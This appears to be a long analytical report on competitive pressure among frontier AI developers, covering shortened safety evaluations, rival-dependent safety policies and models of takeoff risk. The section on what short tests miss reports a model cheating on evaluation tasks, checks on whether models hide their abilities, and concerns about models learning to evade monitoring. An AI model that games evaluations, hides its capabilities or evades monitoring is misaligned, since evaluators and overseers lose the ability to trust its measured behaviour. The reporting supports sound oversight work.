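| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback. After each round, players could see both sides' choices, points, progress and accumulated risk.

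Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people. Many dropped out, mostly by running out of time or failing a comprehension test, which left 338 in the main analysis. The table shows how often they played Unsafe from the second round on, and what each player could expect to earn in a nine-round race if both always made the same choice:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Points if both always play Safe | Points if both always play Unsafe |
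|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their choices among six gambles, a standard measure of appetite for risk, did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

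The prize helps explain why a high maximum risk deterred so few people. With a maximum of 90 percent, a player who makes one Unsafe move in nine rounds against an opponent who always plays Safe wins the entire prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. That strategy earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. In a simple comparison, its members played Unsafe significantly more often than the others, but about 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. The difference in Unsafe play is no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and for the pairing of players.

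### Copying an unsafe opponent

In the result most relevant to rivalry, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players who had just played Safe and were at an average position in the race were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. The opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice (its probability divided by the probability of a Safe one) by about 1.8 or 1.9, depending on the version. A player who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe would have a chance of about 65 percent. These estimates come from logistic regressions, with coefficients of 0.607 and 0.640, that the researchers had not registered in advance.

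The effect is much weaker in another regression that gives each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe. The coefficient is 0.282, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). Some of what looks like copying may therefore be a pattern that both members of a pair had settled into.

The evidence on falling behind is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about 26 percent. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

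Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When success strongly influences which strategies people copy, the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10 percent, it is to always play Unsafe. At 60 percent, it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent, it is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. This suggests that copying an opponent can support either safety or danger, depending on how the players begin. However, the simulation matches the participants' behavior best when success has only a weak influence, so they were not following these strategies very closely.

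### What volunteers can show about companies

The experiment makes it plausible that people take risks partly because a competitor has just done so, even when nothing about the technology has changed. But as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, it does not establish the cause, because each move depends on the whole history of the race. A choice over a £2 prize is also weak evidence of how strongly a board of directors would react with billions of dollars and its reputation at stake. A board has lawyers, safety staff and months to think, but also investors who question delays.

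The game's incentives also differed from those in the AI market. The winner took the whole prize, whereas a company that launches second can still earn a lot, so participants had more reason to take risks than companies do. But an unsafe winner hurt only itself, while real developers can harm the public without bearing all the consequences, which gives them a reason to take risks that participants did not have.

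Participants also had much better information than companies do, because they could see immediately whether an opponent had played Safe. A company can see when a rival launches a model, but usually not how long the rival tested it or which internal model it held back. So if companies do copy each other, they can copy a rushed launch more easily than a careful one, unless developers find a way to show their restraint.

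### Would Chinese developers keep going?

American officials often argue that the United States can't slow down because China wouldn't. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a pause was impossible "because the Chinese won't pause" and nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Chinese companies are launching models quickly. The Indian broadcaster NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of 16 models from ten leading Chinese companies in September. It puts the number from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta at 10 to 12 or more, including variants. That is an average of 1.6 models per Chinese company and at least two per American one. The two counts may not use the same rules, and neither measures how good the models are.

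Chinese companies and officials have stated different aims. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company was pursuing AGI. In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its 2025 "AI Plus" plan focuses more on spreading AI through the economy, with a target of more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. These aims are ambitious, but we can't infer from them what China would do if American companies stopped.

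The September launches don't settle the question either, because American companies were launching models at the same time. Under those conditions, a company that races only when its rivals race would look the same as one that would never stop. Bessent could still be right, but his claim is a prediction about a situation that has not occurred.

It is also hard to reconcile with another American claim. If copying American models is the core of Chinese developers' strategy, as the FBI and two other agencies wrote that same month, a pause in the United States would leave them with fewer new models to copy. They would have to slow down or rely more on their own research. They have capable researchers and might eventually take the lead anyway, but they would first have to catch up. Open-weight models in general lag by about four months, and the lag behind American internal models is probably longer.

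### The missile gap

The United States has built up its forces against an overestimated rival before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. American intelligence analysts projected in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles by about 1960 and 500 by about 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap", and in early 1961 his administration sped up American missile programs.

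The missile gap was in America's favor. Analysts had known what Soviet factories might be able to produce and had too readily assumed that they would produce it. They had few photographs to correct this, because spy planes had covered only part of the country and stopped flying over it after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the United States recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. Analysts could then search much larger areas for launch sites, and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, supported what they found. By September 1961 they had reduced their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, and later accounts put the number as low as four.

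Better information did not end the arms race. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the programs already had military and political support. When American officials announced their lead in October 1961, they exposed Khrushchev's weakness. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for that weakness.

Satellites could correct the estimate because a launch site is large and easy to recognize. They can also find AI data centers, but they can't see the trained models, which are files on the computers inside. Checking how good a rival's internal models are requires access like METR's at Anthropic, and even then the public may not see most of the evidence.

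## What is cut when time is short

Managers who bring a launch forward can save time by shortening the company's own safety tests, giving outside evaluators less time with the model, or delaying the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. They can also change the policy that sets how safe a model must be before launch. Customers notice few of these cuts on launch day, but they would notice a missing feature.

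### GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. An anonymous member of the testing team conceded that the schedule had been tight and that this was not the best way to work. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

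In September, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that safety staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results, because executives wanted to launch before Google's event. A later analysis reportedly found that GPT-4o exceeded an internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. But OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated the persuasion risk as medium, and company policy allowed it to deploy models at that level. With more time, OpenAI might therefore have fixed the problem before launch, but it might still have decided to launch.

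The short schedule also did not apply to every test. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that outside experts had been probing versions of GPT-4o since early March, about ten weeks before the launch.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, made this claim in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch up to beat Google and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. The allegation closely follows the earlier press reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

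### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months in the past. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the testing, blamed competition. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI launched five days after the article appeared. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing.

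OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. In effect, OpenAI accepted that its tests had become shorter but denied that they had become worse.

Public documents partly support the newspaper's report. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launching it. OpenAI says METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini took 15 days, while METR says three weeks, as miclchen notes. Both periods are much shorter than GPT-4's testing period but longer than the "less than a week" that the newspaper reported for other testers.

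### How long outside evaluators had

The table covers models for which a developer or evaluator has disclosed a duration. UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The GPT-4.5 figure comes from that model's system card (OpenAI, 2025), the GPT-5.5 figure from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, and the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max figure from METR's dated log of its work on the model. The other rows rely on miclchen's compilation, which a Claude model researched and a person spot-checked.

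| Model and launch | Evaluator | Disclosed time | Approximate weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 to 15 | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | miclchen |
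| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | At most 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | OpenAI |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. None of the disclosed periods is that long, though GPT-5's comes closest. METR first received a version of GPT-5 on July 10, 20 weekdays before the launch on August 7, but it is unclear whether METR's access lasted until the launch.

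A short evaluation can be reasonable when a model differs little from its predecessor. AEF-1, another standard miclchen quotes, recommends 20 business days for substantially novel systems. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, which it had studied three months earlier and for longer.

The figures do not show a steady decline in testing time. METR had three times as long to test in August 2025 as it had early that year. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that increased access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of past models. The shortest period was in 2026, for Opus 4.6, but it involved a different evaluator and developer. That same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a week with the model.

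Some testing times are unpublished and could change the picture in either direction. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 describes tests by UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular in some detail, but not how long they took. METR (2026) lists the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no dates.

### What a short test can miss

Some dangerous abilities appear only occasionally, so evaluators need many attempts to find them. UK AISI had GPT-5.5 try a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10 percent, three attempts would all fail 73 percent of the time, ten would all fail 35 percent of the time, and 30 would all fail 4 percent of the time.

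Computers can run these attempts in parallel, so extra computing power can make up for a short schedule. This is the best argument for OpenAI's claim that automation makes tests more efficient. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. A company would need about 4,200 chips running day and night to do that in a week. Automated review also helps outside evaluators. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system that read GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not hiding its abilities.

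Automation helps less when evaluators have to invent a new test. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken significant time to develop. A system card can therefore list an outside evaluator that did not have time to reach a conclusion.

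A short schedule also leaves little time to recover from mistakes. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and a second on November 7. On November 12, METR learned that a bug might have affected the second version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, and OpenAI launched the model on November 19. METR collected nearly all the results in its final report after it learned of the bug, so much of the two weeks in the table contributed little to those results.

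For some risks, the kind of access evaluators have matters more than how many days they have. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and also tested a version that the report calls "railfree". It still could not measure the model's abilities reliably, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR estimated that Sol could complete half of software tasks that take a human about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR added that to tell whether a company's models were learning to evade monitoring, evaluators would need a deep access to its internal systems that traditional testing before launch does not provide.

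Evaluators also need to be free to publish what they find. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

### Models that evaluators do not receive

Evaluators may also see only some of the models a company launches. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two evaluation reports for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, while Amar Ujala counted 26 launches by OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-November. Many of those were minor updates. METR also spent part of the year reviewing companies' risk reports and examining Anthropic's internal data, which may have been a better use of its staff than testing every new version.

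In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed an Anthropic model. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would give the institute access to its next models.

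Lack of time does not explain well why UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before launch. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra just before its release, and ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic gave similar American organizations access to Mythos 5.1. According to the same report, British officials worried about growing protectionism among American technology companies. But Anthropic had let the institute test Mythos 5 even though the company restricted that model to selected American organizations, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic has not explained the change. The institute lost its chance to find problems in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

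### Late system cards

Outsiders can check publication dates more easily than the length of internal tests. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, almost three months after launch. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. The company called the release experimental and published a short card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

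When a card is late, customers adopt the model before independent researchers can criticize the evidence for its safety. If the researchers then find a weakness, the company would have to withdraw or restrict a product that people already use, which is harder than postponing its release. A late card does not mean that the company skipped the tests, since staff may have needed more time to write them up.

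Sometimes a later date allows a better review. METR (2026) published its assessment of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 five weeks after the model's launch. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report, and METR had more time to study it than UK AISI had to test the model. The assessment came too late to delay the launch, but it could still influence how Anthropic used the model internally and what it required of the next one.

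### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

A company that lacks time to meet its own safety standard can lower the standard. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted policies that allow this under certain conditions, and both policies refer to what competitors do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it requires. The version published in April 2025, which METR still used as its reference in June 2026, covers the case of another developer releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce its own requirements in that area if it:

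- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announces the change publicly; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's reasoning concerns marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a poorly protected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same request. The argument is weaker when several companies use it at once. If two equally capable models both lack safeguards, each developer can truthfully claim that protecting its own model alone would achieve little, even though protecting both would remove the danger.

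The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could lower its own to 4. A rival with the same policy could not respond by going lower, because its safeguards would already be weaker than OpenAI's. A spiral could still start if each company underestimated the other's safeguards. Both might have safeguards rated 8 but believe the other's were rated 5, and both could then lower their own to 6. OpenAI has promised to confirm the facts first, which guards against this, but outsiders can see little of how a company monitors its models.

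Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, criticized a different part of the revision, saying that OpenAI had quietly weakened its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Fine-tuning is extra training for a particular purpose. Testing these versions can show what a model might do if somebody trained it to be dangerous, but it takes time.

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, although a footnote added in 2024 allowed weaker safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Under the new version, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

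Anthropic defends the change in the policy by arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

This argument has some force if rivals would never stop. If they would stop when Anthropic did, the clause weakens the assurance that could persuade them to do so. A commitment that depends on what rivals do can still support restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. But the clause Axios quotes depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, which rivals can shorten by going faster. Leads in public models are usually too short to allow much delay. A large advantage in internal models might count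 as significant, but only Anthropic can judge that. Anthropic can also wait when the policy does not require it, as it did when it delayed pretraining in November.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives". He blamed them for the race itself because they had spent years resisting laws that would have made their voluntary commitments binding on everyone. A law that applied to every developer would weaken the main argument for both clauses, at least for competitors within the same country.

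In exchange for the looser commitment, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports, some with outside review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first report did not adequately support its claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The review gave the public information that a promise to pause would not have provided, but the process did not require Anthropic to wait for METR's agreement.

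### Research races where quality can be measured

Nobody has a single, objective measure of how carefully a company prepared an AI model, but structural biologists have one for their own work. They determine the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used this archive to test whether competition lowers quality.

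In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who keeps working improves the result but risks a rival publishing first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them most. To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential from information available before the work began. They found that projects with higher potential attracted more competition, took less time and produced lower-quality structures.

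Quality might be lower for important proteins because they are harder to work with. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The link between potential and poor quality was weaker among them, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the decline. These scientists may differ from the others in other ways, though, because they weren't randomly assigned to their jobs.

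*Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) applies the idea to AI. It studies 66,935 derivative models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. Each was adapted from another developer's base model and released within a year of it. With downloads held constant, the paper estimates that releasing a derivative 180 days later is associated with about 18 percent fewer likes from users. Doubling the number of derivatives of the same base model released that week is associated with about 4.5 percent fewer likes.

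Liu and colleagues use likes as a stand-in for quality but acknowledge that likes don't measure performance or safety. The study can therefore show that users reward speed, but not that hurried models are worse. The reward may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted likes once, in February 2026, when later models had had less time to collect them. For a base model from January 2024, a derivative released 180 days after the first ones had about 24 percent less time. Adjusting for downloads, which also build up over time, reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

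In *Scooped!*, another study of the Protein Data Bank, Hill and Stein found that the losing team's paper received about 45 percent of the two papers' combined citations. The structural biologists they surveyed expected a larger loss. Scientists may therefore rush their work partly because they overestimate how much they lose by coming second. AI managers could make the same mistake, and they have no comparable record of close races to learn from.

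## How much of the pace comes from rivalry

Hill and Stein could compare proteins that attracted many competing teams with proteins that attracted few. Nobody can make a similar comparison for frontier AI, because every recent frontier model came from a company with close rivals. Judging how much rivalry adds to the pace therefore requires estimating how fast the same companies, with the same engineers and customers, would move if none of them feared being overtaken.

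### What would push the companies forward anyway

Frontier models improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power and better methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six a year. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth of "effective compute", which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively puts at about tenfold a year. The algorithmic rate is especially uncertain, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

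Computing power and algorithms would both keep improving without rivals, but probably more slowly, because fear of falling behind is one reason companies buy so many chips. If computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If companies without rivals only doubled their computing power each year, and algorithms still improved threefold, effective compute would grow sixfold a year, and a twelvefold gain would take nearly 17 months.

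The slowdown would be greater if better algorithms also depended on growing computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that they do and that much of the measured improvement may come from training at larger scales rather than from a series of new ideas. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as the growth of computing power, a year's progress would take 24 months.

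Developers also use their own models to speed up research, and a company without rivals would have good reason to do the same. The effect of customer demand is less clear. A company with no competitors could still earn more from a better model, but it could wait, since its customers would keep paying for the old one. Serving those customers also takes up chips that researchers could otherwise use.

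### Three companies and a shared danger

The economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much rivalry contributes to the pace of AI development in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models a future "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of three companies chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months regardless of that choice, so a slower company reaches the later stages with more chips. Cutting the share spent on capabilities from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

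A catastrophe at any one of the three companies destroys the future profits of all of them. The danger grows with capability and with the speed of progress, and it falls as safety researchers learn more. A year of safety research cuts the danger of every later stage by almost two-thirds, so a slower takeoff is safer with Gan's main numbers.

Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. If three companies are level, each has a one-third chance of winning it, but a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance.

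A company accepts another month of delay only if the month makes the takeoff safe enough to be worth it. Gan measures safety by cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. For three racing companies, the reduction that justifies a month's delay is:

required reduction = 3 × (cost of waiting + cost of falling behind)

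Each month of delay lowers the value of a company's expected profits by 0.25 percent because later profits are worth less, and by about another 2.5 percent because the company is less likely to win the prize. The sum is multiplied by three because each company bears the full loss from its own delay but counts only its own loss in a catastrophe, a third of the total. This gives about 8.3 percent, or 0.083 of cumulative hazard.

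Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every company and maximizes their combined payoff. Under this rule, no company falls behind and every company's losses count, so a month's delay needs to reduce the hazard by only 0.25 percent to be worthwhile.

| What the companies take into account | Required reduction per month | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
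|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: the prize, and only their own losses | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all the losses they cause | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize, and only their own losses | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own.

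The third row comes closest to a world in which nobody fears being overtaken. In that row, the takeoff lasts 55 months instead of 18. It is still somewhat faster than under the common rule, because each company ignores the losses it might cause the other two.

### Dividing the blame

The two causes of haste multiply each other, so the share that belongs to the contest depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest from the full race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies already count all the losses they cause, removing the contest lowers the chance only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the gap. Gan reports both orders and their average, for two levels of danger:

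| Contest's share of the gap in catastrophe probability | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

These percentages divide up the risk. For speed, Gan's formula for arrival dates splits the extra months similarly, with the contest responsible for an average of about 68 percent in the more dangerous case and 44 percent in the less dangerous one. In the less dangerous case, the common rule would lengthen the takeoff to about 48 months.

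The number of rivals also makes a large difference. In the more dangerous case, two companies would take about 28 months, while four or five would take less than 15. One careful company would reduce the risk much less than a common rule would. If it alone cut its research to the level set by the rule, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall 27 percent as much as under the rule.

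### A contest fitted to an assumption

The figures of 18 months, 75 percent and three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain.

Gan also assumes the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. The model assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research. Its other motives would justify a required reduction of only 0.75 percent, so Gan sets the contest's strength to supply the remaining 7.5. The model therefore cannot show that real companies race mainly for the prize. Scientific ambition and revenue from new models might also make companies hurry, but the model leaves both out, so it attributes their effect to the contest. The takeoff would last 29 months if the contest were half as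 decisive, and less than 15 if it were twice as decisive.

The contest also explains less of the pace when the danger is lower. When the contest is removed first, its share falls from 69 percent at a full-speed risk of 25 percent to 35 percent at a risk of 15 percent, and reaches zero at about 12 percent. Below that level, companies would spend at least half of their computing power on research even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier. Rivalry thus makes the most difference to managers who believe that speed is dangerous, because those who believe the danger is small would hurry even without rivals.

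The 69 months may also be too long. Each company in the model has to keep the same research share throughout, even though three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. Companies that could change their pace might move quickly at first and slow down near the end.

### Steady progress in smaller steps

Gan's takeoff has not happened, but Epoch AI has measured the pace of existing models. The best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in a nearly straight line. For models without reasoning, the best score rose by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, using data back to 2021, found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement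 learning, so it has an obvious technical explanation.

Launches became more frequent around the same time. Epoch has scored 24 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI released in the year to August 2024, 44 from the next year and 43 from the year after. These counts are only a rough guide, because Epoch does not score every model.

The models that set new records are more revealing:

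| Period | New records | Average time between records | Average gain per record | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5 | 66 days | 2.7 points | 14.8 points |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 7 | 44 days | 1.8 points | 14.9 points |

Records came 50% more often in the second period, but each raised the score by less, and the yearly gain hardly changed. This would be expected if competition mostly led companies to divide the same progress into more launches. But the evidence is thin. Several of these records beat the previous one by less than the uncertainty in the scores, and some belong to more expensive "Pro" versions of a model. Globaia also points out that the index has an arbitrary scale, so a straight line on it does not necessarily mean that abilities improve at a constant rate.

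Earlier launches can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose the scores of a company's internal models rise by 12 points a year, and over two years the company shortens the wait before launch from six months to two. Its released models cover 28 months of progress in 24 months, so their scores rise by 14 points a year. The extra 2 points disappear once the wait cannot get any shorter.

The line could be steady even if rivalry speeds up progress, because rivalry may have been strong throughout. Companies have also had to multiply their computing power every year to keep the line straight. If computing power only doubled each year, instead of quadrupling as in the example above, the index would rise by about 10 points a year instead of 14, or by 7 if algorithmic progress slowed too. This assumes that the index rises in proportion to the number of times effective compute doubles. Rivalry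 could therefore have raised the rate of progress considerably by increasing spending, but nobody knows how much of the spending it explains. There is better evidence that rivalry affects launch dates, since some companies have clearly moved a launch in response to a competitor.

### What the public gains from competition

Economists usually welcome competition, and AI customers have benefited from it, for example through the price cuts of November 2026. Prices would have fallen somewhat even without rivalry, because better chips and algorithms also make models cheaper to run. *From AGI to ASI* reports cost reductions on a scale similar to the gains in training. But a company without competitors could have kept more of the savings as profit.

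Competition can also widen access, especially when a developer publishes a model's weights, but rivals have reasons to restrict access too. oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes states and companies that control AI infrastructure using it to protect their strategic advantage over competitors. In Gan's model, a race takes computing power from customers. They receive 45 percent of it during the race and about 95 percent under the common rule, although the models they use improve more slowly under that rule. Gan leaves customers' benefits out of the calculation, so the common rule is best for the three companies but not necessarily for everyone else.

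Early launches may expose faults sooner. Suppose a dangerous answer appears once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, while users who hold a million have a 63 percent chance. AI Futures Project makes a related argument that releasing models to the public before companies use them for their own research gives society more time to respond. But when users find a fault this way, they suffer the harm. A limited release can reveal many of the same faults with fewer people at risk. Finding faults early also helps only if the developer fixes them before launching a stronger model.

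### When the race is a sales pitch

Some critics argue that talk of a race helps create one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the story of a race as a risk separate from those of an actual race. The mechanism is the self-fulfilling expectation described in *Racing to Ruin*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold.

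Technology companies and investors also use the story of a race with China to seek funding and oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill on safety testing by warning that it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this kind of argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Politicians make this argument too. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation".

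The evidence that China is racing toward AGI is mixed. Transformer notes that the government's "AI Plus" plan does not mention AGI and that Beijing has not brought the country's computing power under central control, as a large state project would require. But China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they are pursuing it. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his earlier warning.

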